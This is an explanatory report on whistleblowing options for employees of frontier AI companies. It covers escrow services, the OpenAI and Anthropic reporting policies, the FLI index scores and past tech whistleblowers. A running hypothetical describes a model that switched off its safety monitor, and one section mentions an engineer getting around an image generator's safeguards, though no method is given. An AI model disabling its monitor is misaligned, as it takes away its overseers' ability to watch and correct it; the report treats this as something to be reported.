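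AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert's answer will be correct. False reassurance is worse than a false alarm, because a lawyer or a second expert will probably catch a false alarm, but an insider who hears that her finding is normal may drop the matter. She should be wary of a reassuring answer if her question was vague.

She should also ask who the experts are, since AIWI does not tell her by default. AIWI promises experts with no meaningful ties to her organisation, but it asks only what type of organisation she works for. Unless she names her employer, AIWI can't check for ties to that company. She could instead ask for experts with no ties to any frontier company.

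AIWI does not appear to have published how many questions Third Opinion has received, or how many of the people who asked later made a report.

### Consulting an expert through a lawyer

According to AIWI, a lawyer can bring in technical experts under attorney-client privilege, which protects their communications from subpoenas. The expert can then see the real numbers and logs. American courts sometimes extend privilege in this way. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended it to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, but added that privilege would not apply if the client wanted the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

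The engineer's lawyer should therefore hire the expert and use the expert's answer to give legal advice, such as whether the monitor's failures breach the company's safety framework. If the engineer only wants to know whether her test was sound, the claim to privilege is weaker. An expert who first answered her through Third Opinion could later work for her lawyer, but that would probably not make the earlier answers privileged.

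Privilege does not determine whether a whistleblower may share trade secrets with an expert. The federal immunity lists lawyers and government officials as permitted recipients, but not experts whom a lawyer hires. A careful lawyer would give the expert only the details needed to answer the question. If the expert later testifies, the company can usually ask what the testimony relies on, so lawyers often use one expert for private advice and another for testimony.

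Third Opinion works well for questions about general practice, such as whether other developers publish a certain kind of test. But the engineer is better off going through a lawyer when the answer depends on her company's own data.

### Psst's Safe

In January 2025, Psst launched the Safe, its encrypted form for submitting concerns. Depositors can ask for a lawyer immediately, ask for one only if another deposit matches theirs, or store a dated record that nobody else reads. The storage option did not yet work when GIJN examined the Safe during its first year.

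Psst's lawyers find matches by comparing labels such as the company, the department and the type of concern. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they decide to work together. Depositors who ask for contact confirm that they want legal advice, which supports Psst's claim that privilege covers their deposits. That claim is weaker for people who only store a record.

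The encryption has limits. TIME notes that a Psst lawyer can use the decryption key, so an opponent could sue to obtain it, though Psst says it would fight such a demand. Psst also says that an intruder would see only garbled code, but its lawyers leave the company and area of work unencrypted for matching. If those labels pointed to a team of ten, an intruder could learn that someone on that team had a concern.

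Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst in 2025 on tools that could reduce this reliance on trust. Nora Trapp, an engineer there, describes a prototype that splits each encrypted report among several independent servers. The servers release their pieces only when enough matching reports arrive, so no single administrator can open a report early. Another prototype lets an insider prove where she works by sending a computer-generated grocery list from her work email to her personal account. The email's digital signature shows it came from the company's server, and the unique list shows she sent it. The message looks innocent, but an employer that knew the method might search for such lists.

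### Why wait for a second reporter?

The Safe is an information escrow, in which a third party holds information and releases it only under agreed conditions. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed this for sexual harassment complaints and suggested that it could also help whistleblowers. The first person to complain faces retaliation alone, and it is her word against the accused's. She may also doubt that what happened was wrong until she hears that someone else objected. As a result, each person may wait for someone else to complain first.

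An escrow lets the first person report without standing alone, because nobody acts on her report until a second one arrives. The second person doesn't know about the first report, so investigators have less reason to suspect copying. A second report adds less in AI cases, because two engineers who read the same test log provide largely the same evidence, rather than the evidence of a pattern that two students provide when they describe separate incidents. Still, the second engineer can confirm that the log is genuine and may know something the first doesn't, such as which manager saw it.

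Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who each harassed one to four students. They assumed that 10 percent of victims would complain directly if no escrow existed. They also assumed that, if an escrow were available, 5 percent of those victims would use it instead, as would 15 percent of those who would otherwise have stayed silent. The escrow raised the average chance that a harasser faced an investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. But nearly three quarters of the deposits were never matched, and that share rose to 97 percent when release required three deposits.

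When the researchers assumed that 70 percent of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations, because some who would have complained waited instead. It also protected professors who had harassed only one student. The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

The chance of a match depends heavily on how many people at the AI company know about the problem. Suppose four colleagues saw the engineer's results and each has an independent 10 percent chance of using the Safe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If each has only a 2 percent chance, it falls to about 8 percent. If only the engineer saw the results, waiting for a match is pointless because no one else can report them.

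Colleagues may also stay silent to avoid scrutiny of their own conduct. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models hospital staff who believe a report but do not support it for this reason. Protecting their jobs does not remove the fear of scrutiny. A colleague who approved the faulty monitor would be in a similar position.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), another theoretical paper, finds that accusations become less credible when each accuser's decision depends on what she expects others to do. It adds that even a small risk of a leak brings back some fear of retaliation. According to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), distrust can also prevent matches, because an escrow cannot match a victim who trusts it with one who doesn't.

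### Results from Callisto

Psst loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual assault at American universities. Thirteen universities with more than 100,000 students had used it by 2018. Callisto reports that in a two-year pilot of its current system, Callisto Vault, 15 percent of entries submitted for matching produced a match. Some matches connected survivors at different universities, who would have been unlikely to find each other otherwise.

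A report by the New York Health Foundation, which funded an earlier version of the system, covers the 2018–19 academic year. Students created 280 records, and 87 "were submitted into a match". This could mean that 87 records matched, but it seems more likely that students only entered them for matching, given the 15 percent rate in the later pilot. More than 30 cases reached the university officials responsible for investigating them. None of these figures shows whether the system reduced assaults.

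Matching people will probably be harder for the Safe than for Callisto. Callisto uses a precise identifier, such as the perpetrator's phone number, but two engineers using the Safe might label the same faulty monitor differently, one as "security" and the other as "model safety". Two deposits labelled "safety" at one company might also concern unrelated problems. Psst's lawyers can spot this when they read both, but an automatic system that relied only on labels could release unrelated reports together.

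Of the 55 people who used the Safe in its first year, at least one matched with a colleague, according to GIJN. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, could not give details but said Psst needed to make the matching feature better known. J-PAL's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*, which describes an experiment with a helpline for Bangladeshi garment workers, says little is known about how escrows perform in practice.

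### When waiting costs too much

Suppose officials act on 20 percent of reports from one person and 50 percent of reports from two, and the engineer has a 10 percent chance of finding a match within two weeks. If she waits two weeks and then reports alone if necessary, the chance that officials act rises from 20 to 23 percent. If the company plans to release the model in ten days, her report will come too late to stop the release. If the release is a year away, she loses little by waiting.

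Waiting might still be safer for her personally. Gibson told TIME that when several former Microsoft employees disclosed information through Psst, the company could not immediately tell who had supplied it. But a deposit in the Safe is not a report to an employer or an authority, so if the company fires the engineer while she waits, she may have no protected disclosure to base a claim on. Waiting can also cost her money, because under the False Claims Act only the first person to sue over a fraud can normally claim a share of what the government recovers.

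Ayres and Unkovic would let people turn a deposit into a direct complaint at any time but not withdraw it for a year or two, to deter those who make a deposit only to find out whether someone else has complained. Psst lets people back out whenever they like, which is easier on a frightened employee but offers less protection against this kind of probing. A manager could pose as a worried engineer and, if Psst's lawyers called about a match, learn that a real one had come forward. Requiring proof of employment would not prevent this, since the manager works there too.

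An insider who fears imminent harm should choose the Safe's immediate legal consultation. If she cannot wait a few days for a meeting, she should contact Psst's lawyers on Signal.

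## Reporting channels inside the companies

Three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their organisation, according to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*. How a company handles such a report depends on its own procedures, and among the frontier AI companies only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy.

OpenAI published the first version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. On January 12, 2026, it replaced that version with a 13-page one (OpenAI, 2026), which its website still linked to in July. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models. It updated the reporting policy in early 2026.

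### A report's path through OpenAI

Suppose the San Francisco engineer whose model switched off its monitor worked at OpenAI. The company would prefer her to raise the problem in ordinary safety discussions. If that fails or feels unsafe, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI promises it has no access to metadata that could identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can ask her questions through the line without learning her name.

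Her report then follows one of two procedures. If OpenAI classifies it as misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI promises her an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and may inform the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious.

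If OpenAI classifies a report as an AI safety concern, compliance and technical experts check whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, but there is no formal investigation. They may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and that the right people are involved, which could end the review. Otherwise they can escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body whose advice leaders can override) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadlines for this review, and OpenAI promises only to tell the person who made the report when it is over.

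The second procedure would help the engineer a lot if senior managers had never heard about the faulty monitor. But if they already knew and had decided to keep using the model, it would help her little, because the review does not cover whether that decision was right.

The wording of an employee's report may affect which procedure the company follows. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework, as an AI safety concern, but it treats any violation of law related to the safe development of AI as misconduct. Since a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks SB 53, the employee should name both the law and the framework and ask for an investigation.

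### A report's path through Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains, employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider of reporting systems. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer's behaviour go to Anthropic's president.

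Reports go first to this officer, who understands the RSP. But he is also the executive responsible for preventing breaches, so almost any report of a breach implies some criticism of him, even if it doesn't accuse him personally. The president is a better recipient in the worst cases, although she is also an executive and a co-founder. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed the March 2026 version of the policy, gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives. OpenAI and Google each scored 10.

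Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that its 2026 update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The informal option should help employees who are unsure whether they have anything to report. Other violations of law or company policy fall under a separate internal policy that Anthropic has not published.

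A channel for reporting RSP breaches also covers less if Anthropic commits to less in the RSP. FLI's expert reviewers criticised version 3.0 for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally. An employee who thought Anthropic should have paused might once have reported a breach, but would now find it harder to identify one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still changing and reached version 3.4 in July.

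Neither company offers a formal right to appeal. OpenAI warns that some concerns may not be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction". An employee who disagrees with the outcome can still report the concern to an authority. OpenAI's policy allows this at any time without notifying the company, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In a three-page policy, OpenAI (2024) told employees to take concerns to their manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. AIWI reviewed the policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It objected in particular that the legal team controlled the process, that OpenAI did not promise to keep whistleblowers informed, and that it was unclear what would trigger an independent investigation.

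AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's revised policy wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. Compliance now coordinates reports, and AI safety concerns have their own category. In some cases, including those involving retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before it received the recommendations, so it is unclear how much they influenced it.

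AIWI also praised the new deadlines, but they appear only in the section on misconduct, so they do much less for people reporting dangerous models, the group AIWI exists to help. AIWI also noted that the policy omits several things SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things in practice, but an employee would not know it from reading the policy.

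The Information covered the revision under the headline "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy". The broader scope of OpenAI's policy supports that judgement, since it covers fraud, harassment, legal violations and AI safety in one public document. On AI safety alone, the case for Anthropic's policy is stronger. Anthropic told FLI that its policy explicitly covers misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, and OpenAI did not select that option.

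OpenAI's whistleblower protection policy also lists misconduct that the company can punish, including improper access to systems, unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. These examples closely resemble the accusations reported against the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in September 2026. An employee should read that list as carefully as the promise not to retaliate before contacting anyone outside the company.

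### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

The most recent comparison of the other companies is FLI's, based on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

**Google DeepMind** has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct names reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. In late 2025, Google told the Future of Life Institute (2025), in response to a questionnaire, that its internal policies also covered breaches of its AI safety framework and concerns about losing control of a model, and that staff could report anonymously. In an interview with Fortune (2025), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's openness about its policy as a sign of progress. But Google has not published the text of the internal policies.

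**Meta** gives all staff a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and summarises it in its public code of conduct. It told FLI that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. These reports would ultimately reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer could act on a report, but would often be the person with the most to lose from a delayed release.

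**xAI** has disclosed the least. It did not answer FLI's 2026 survey, so the best evidence is what it told FLI in 2025. At that time, its policy covered legal violations but none of the AI safety concerns on FLI's list. The policy allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical protection for the reporter's identity, and it set no deadlines. xAI has also said that employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

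### How the AI Safety Index scores the policies

FLI rates each policy on 29 items drawn from an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, plus some additions specific to AI. Each item receives 0 to 10 points, with 0 if the company has disclosed nothing about it. The overall score is the average of five category scores. The table shows FLI's July 2026 results and the overall scores from the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

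| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall, July 2026** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| **Overall, late 2025** | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

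Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5 in July 2026, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

The companies score lowest on what happens after they receive a report. None showed that it measures how well its system works or has outsiders audit it. Only Meta earned any points for governance, for describing its staff training.

Meta's score more than doubled in 2026, probably because the company disclosed more. According to Fortune, Meta was the only American company that did not answer the 2025 survey. It answered in 2026. The higher score is not evidence that Meta treats whistleblowers better.

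The order of the top three companies means little. Google told FLI that nothing had changed since the previous year, yet its overall score rose by 0.7, more than twice the gap between first and third place. Google's score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0, as did OpenAI's, although OpenAI's 2026 policy describes such a system. Restoring those ten points would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6.

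All these scores are based on documents and companies' answers, which FLI says it cannot independently verify. AIWI supported the research on policy quality, so the Index is not a fully independent check on AIWI's assessments.

FLI examines the companies' reporting culture and track record separately from their policies. A panel of experts considers this evidence along with policy quality and corporate structure, and gives each company one grade for governance and accountability. In July 2026 Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The reviewers found that several companies' records did not match their policies. They were harshest on Meta, because it was still enforcing its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams.

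Some of the evidence on practice is weak. The reviewers mentioned retaliation complaints at Google, but a London tribunal had dismissed all the claims in one of the cases FLI listed, which Victoria Woodall, a sales employee, had brought. The evidence also ends six days before Devin Kim sued xAI and about three months before OpenAI fired the three researchers. The next edition will be a better test of whether a good policy predicts good treatment of whistleblowers.

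### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI started its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, and more than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. AIWI distinguishes two levels of transparency beyond a bare statement that a policy exists:

- **Level 1** is the full policy. It should show who has protection, what they can report, who investigates, how long each step takes and how to appeal.
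- **Level 2** is evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of whistleblowers who later left, and how satisfied they were.

AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. OpenAI has done so, and Anthropic has done so for RSP breaches. Neither has reached Level 2. AIWI considers Anthropic the closest, because it has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy and to internal and external reviews. Anthropic has also informally shared some information about the use of its channel, as part of a review with METR.

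Level 2 would be ordinary practice in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. FLI names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems. Case statistics are most useful alongside a survey of whether employees know about the channel and trust it.

According to The Information, some companies were supportive of the campaign, but one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The article did not name that company.

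The companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees". When FLI asked Meta why in 2026, Meta replied that all its staff could read the policy and that its code of conduct contained a summary. Neither company explained in its answer what harm publication would do. AIWI argues that publication would do no harm, because these policies describe procedures and rights, not trade secrets. OpenAI has published its policy since 2024 without any obvious damage to its business.

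### What insiders say about the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and ran an anonymous survey. A large share of interviewees did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One survey respondent said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and a former insider said that managers were automatically told who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, employees can draw suspicion just by learning how to report.

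AIWI's research also suggests that employees expect a report to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder. OpenAI's policy forbids deliberately isolating someone who has raised a concern, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. An employee whose reviews became critical after a report would have to show that the criticism was not honest.

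AIWI does not say on its campaign page how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do, so the interviews cannot show how common distrust is. The interviews are better evidence that some employees don't know their options, and a company could easily check this with its own survey.

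### Who should handle the reports?

OpenAI says it wants to hear concerns first because safety questions need a lot of context, and because internal reports let it understand and fix problems early. OpenAI (2026) also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It forbids revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, partly because of the technology's importance to national security. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have used the trade-secret argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

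There are good reasons to have an internal channel, but who runs it also matters. The National Whistleblower Center, quoted by AIWI, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. A company lawyer who learns that a model is dangerous may work hard to get it fixed, but may later have to defend the company against the employee who reported it. The company could also claim attorney-client privilege over notes from the investigation, which would make retaliation harder to prove. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that rules this out.

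Moving reports from Legal to Compliance only partly solves the problem. AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's policy how independent its Compliance team is of the legal department and executives. FLI gave OpenAI 3 out of 10 for having an impartial recipient, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 8 for Google. An AI company could do better by sending anonymous reports about catastrophic risk to Compliance and an independent director at the same time, so that no executive could close a case alone.

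Critics also point to retaliation, and AIWI states that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But if about three quarters of whistleblowers start internally, they would account for most cases even if their risk were no higher than anyone else's. An employer also can't punish someone for a confidential tip that it never hears about. The figure therefore supports only the conclusion that an internal report exposes an employee in a way that a confidential report to an authority does not.

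Promises in a company policy may not protect her either. AIWI warns that these promises do not create enforceable rights unless the company explicitly says so, and that the at-will terms in most American employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion. If OpenAI broke its promise of an update within 30 days, for example, the engineer would probably have no claim for that alone and would have to rely on the whistleblower statutes.

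## What earlier technology whistleblowers achieved

Technology workers took concerns to regulators, legislators and the press for years before any AI company published a whistleblowing policy. They deserve some of the credit that supporters give them for new laws, safer products and reorganised companies, but several of these changes had begun before the whistleblower spoke, and some cases produced little except publicity.

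### Frances Haugen at Facebook

Frances Haugen led Facebook's work on civic misinformation until the company dissolved her team after the 2020 US election. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told senators that Facebook's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but would not, because they put profits first. She argued that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook" and asked Congress to give outside researchers full access to the company's data.

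By the time Haugen went public, a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid was representing her for free. According to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, the lawyer helped her obtain federal whistleblower protection through the SEC and plan the release of the documents. In September and October 2021, the documents went to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. Haugen revealed her name in a television interview on October 3 and testified to the Senate two days later. The SEC complaints gave her legal protection, the newspaper made the findings public, and the Senate hearing let her explain them under oath.

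Facebook called the documents stolen but never sued Haugen. Whistleblower Aid had raised money from the public in case it did. She could also take the risk more easily than most whistleblowers, since she had already left the company and told The New York Times that early investments in cryptocurrency had left her financially secure.

Haugen's lawyers filed eight complaints with the SEC, which can pass them to the Justice Department and state attorneys general, according to Just Security. Two more followed in February 2022, about misinformation on climate change and COVID-19 (The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19 misinformation*). The lawyers had to present harm to users as deception of investors, and lawyers who spoke to Fox Business for *Facebook Whistleblower’s Claims Test SEC’s Reach* thought some of her claims were not traditional securities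 fraud. Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021) pointed out that the SEC would have to prove that Facebook knowingly made false statements that mattered to investors.

Five years later, no SEC charge based on her complaints appears to be public. Meta (2026), formerly Facebook, confirmed in its first-quarter 2026 report that government investigations over a former employee's allegations began in September 2021, but it reported no SEC charge arising from them. Shareholders have got further. They sued in October 2021, and in September 2024 a judge allowed their claims about content enforcement and users' well-being to proceed. In 2026, Meta was still trying to have the case dismissed.

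AIWI also lists an attempt by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), begun in May 2023, to tighten its privacy order against Meta and stop the company from making money from children's data. Haugen may have made the agency more willing to act, but its case relied mainly on weaknesses that an independent assessor had found in Meta's privacy programme and on problems with the Messenger Kids app, rather than on information from her. The FTC put the proceeding on hold in July 2025 while Meta challenged it in court.

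**What Facebook changed.** Her clearest effect on a product was that Facebook paused development of a version of Instagram for children. AIWI says the pause followed both the newspaper reports and her testimony, but Facebook announced it on September 27, eight days before she testified. The documents very probably contributed, because the newspaper had published Instagram's internal research on teenage girls two weeks before the announcement. But 44 attorneys general had already asked Facebook in May to drop the plan.

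The evidence for two other supposed effects is much weaker. AIWI mentions a 5 percent fall in Facebook's share price, but on that day the company's services were down for about six hours and technology shares fell generally. Some commentators also linked Facebook's new name, Meta, to the scandal. Mark Zuckerberg had already said in July 2021 that he wanted to turn Facebook into a "metaverse company", so the scandal may have affected the timing but did not create the plan.

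The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which AIWI says Haugen's testimony "directly shaped", were both published in draft before she testified. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, when Haugen still worked at Facebook. The proposal already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they created, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, which is much of what she later asked for. The British government published its draft bill in May 2021, the month she left.

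Haugen could still have influenced the details. She spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, about five weeks before its lead committee voted on the text, and the parliamentary committee examining the British draft cited her evidence in its report. The EU later added a ban on targeting advertisements at children, but some members of the European Parliament had campaigned against targeted advertising since 2020. She probably strengthened support for two laws already in progress. The American bills she supported, including the Kids Online Safety Act, had not passed when AIWI wrote its account.

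Haugen's largest effect may be in American courts. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on children, citing the newly published research. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and a Los Angeles jury awarded a user $6 million, 70 percent of it from Meta. In August, Newsquawk's *Meta (META) to pay USD 18bln over 10 years* (2026) reported that Meta would pay $18 billion over a decade for young people's online safety. Haugen helped start this process, but much of the evidence came from other people. New Mexico's case relied heavily on the state's own undercover accounts, and plaintiffs in such cases have since obtained many more internal documents.

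Haugen's disclosures may also have made Meta more secretive. In September 2025, the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) reported allegations by former virtual reality staff that, after her disclosures, lawyers told researchers to run sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege, which would help Meta keep the results out of court. Meta denied suppressing research. An AI company could do the same with its safety tests, leaving future whistleblowers with fewer documents they could safely disclose.

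### Peiter Zatko at Twitter

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a prominent hacker known as Mudge, as head of security in November 2020, after attackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others. The company fired him in January 2022, citing poor performance. That July, Whistleblower Aid sent his disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department.

Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's servers ran outdated software, that far too many employees had access to sensitive systems, and that executives had misled the board about both. He also said that Twitter had never complied with a 2011 FTC order to protect users' data. Breaking an FTC order is clearly illegal, so he could allege a clear violation of the law, which Haugen mostly could not. Twitter's chief executive called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies.

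A redacted copy went to Congress, and The Washington Post and CNN published the story in August after obtaining a copy from a congressional aide. Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 13. He therefore received nearly as much publicity as Haugen, although he made all his formal reports to the government, where the law protected him best.

The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2022, shortly before Peiter Zatko filed his whistleblower complaint, Twitter agreed to pay him about $7 million for lost pay and shares. The settlement required confidentiality but allowed him to make whistleblower complaints to the government and testify to Congress. A lawyer negotiating an AI researcher's exit should insist on the same two exceptions. Zatko's career recovered, and he later worked for the US government's cybersecurity agency and its defence research agency, DARPA.

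The FTC's $150 million fine against Twitter in May 2022 did not result from Zatko's disclosures. He had not yet filed them, and the fine concerned Twitter's use of phone numbers and email addresses for advertising. The FTC did investigate Twitter's security after his complaint, and in November 2023 a judge rejected the company's attempt to escape the agency's order. By then Musk had bought Twitter and dismissed much of its staff, including people responsible for privacy and security, which gave the FTC new reasons to investigate.

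No SEC, FTC or Justice Department penalty based on Zatko's allegations appears to be public, and Congress passed no law in response. Musk, who was trying to abandon the purchase, added the allegations to his court case but completed the deal in October at the original price. Because he then replaced the management and reorganised the company, nobody can tell what Zatko's disclosures alone would have changed.

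### Two researchers at Google

Jack Poulson was a research scientist at Google when the news site The Intercept revealed in August 2018 that the company was secretly building Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. He asked internally for an explanation for about a month, then resigned and took his objections to the press and the Senate. He gave up a well-paid job, and no legal support for him is publicly known. Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* lists him as the executive director of Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that scrutinises technology companies.

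Google confirmed in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly. AIWI reasonably says that Poulson contributed to this, but Google might well have ended the project without him. An anonymous leak had exposed it before he resigned, about 1,400 of his colleagues had signed a letter of protest, and Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called on Google to stop.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and her co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental costs. According to AIWI, her manager approved it before executives blocked publication. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. She had no publicly known legal support, but about 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, and several members of Congress questioned Google. She later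 founded an independent research institute.

AIWI credits Gebru's case with structural changes, including a new responsible-AI unit. Google announced the unit in February 2021, but fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, the same week. The new unit doesn't show that researchers became freer to publish unwelcome findings. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute still noted Google's repeated conflicts with employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. Gebru's greater achievement was probably the paper itself, which appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models.

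### Lukasz Krupski at Tesla

Lukasz Krupski prepared Tesla's cars for delivery in Norway. Soon after he joined in 2018, he burned himself stopping a car fire at a motor show. Musk thanked him and invited further feedback. When he then reported fire hazards, managers moved him to a less visible position and disciplined him, according to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*. He later found thousands of customer complaints about cars accelerating or braking unexpectedly. In November 2021 he reported to the SEC and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla dismissed him the next month.

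Lukasz Krupski gave internal Tesla documents to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which began publishing them in May 2023. Tesla went to court, and police searched his home and seized his devices. In July 2024 a Norwegian court lifted an injunction against him. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* quotes the court's finding that he had tried to report internally without being heard. That December, a court ruled that Tesla had unlawfully retaliated against him.

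Even so, winning did not make up for what Krupski had lost. He had asked for €250,000, but Carscoops reported that the court awarded him a little over €10,000 and ordered Tesla to pay more than €170,000 in legal fees. Without the fee order, his legal bill would have been many times his compensation. Krupski writes on his fundraising page, *Support Truth and Justice*, that Norway's Supreme Court refused Tesla's final appeal in March 2026, but that he remains unemployed and deeply in debt. He had a further compensation hearing scheduled for April.

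AIWI says his reports contributed to Tesla's recall of two million vehicles in December 2023. But the investigation that led to the recall began in August 2021, three months before he contacted NHTSA. The agency opened it after Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. The recall was a software update meant to keep drivers attentive, whereas many of the complaints he exposed were about sudden acceleration and braking. His documents may have helped the investigators, but no public evidence shows that the recall depended on them.

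### Shane Jones at Microsoft

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found a way around the safeguards of the OpenAI model behind Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator. He also found that innocent requests could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove it. In March 2024 he wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board and spoke to CNBC. No lawyer is publicly known to have helped him.

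Within days, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts CNBC had described. No other cause fits that timing so well, which makes this one of the most convincing examples of a whistleblower changing a product. But the change was small. CNBC could still produce violent images with other prompts, and Microsoft never withdrew the product, which Jones had asked it to do. He kept his job, so as far as is known, he suffered the least of the whistleblowers in these cases.

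### Did every case lead to change?

In March 2026, AIWI published a comparison of six named whistleblowers: Haugen, Gebru, Poulson, Krupski, Jones and Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares to remain free to criticise the company. The comparison did not include Zatko. AIWI found that each case had some impact on the company involved, that the whistleblowers usually tried internal channels first, and that half were known to have had legal support. It warns that the last figure is probably too low, because people don't always disclose such help.

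AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as company impact. By that standard a company that attracts bad headlines and changes nothing is still a success for the whistleblower. Separating the kinds of change gives a more modest result:

| | New law | Product change | Reorganisation | Publicity and inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen | May have influenced details of EU and UK laws already in draft | Pause of Instagram for children | None clearly linked | Hearings, investigations and lawsuits |
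| Zatko | None | None clearly linked | None clearly linked | Senate hearing, FTC investigation |
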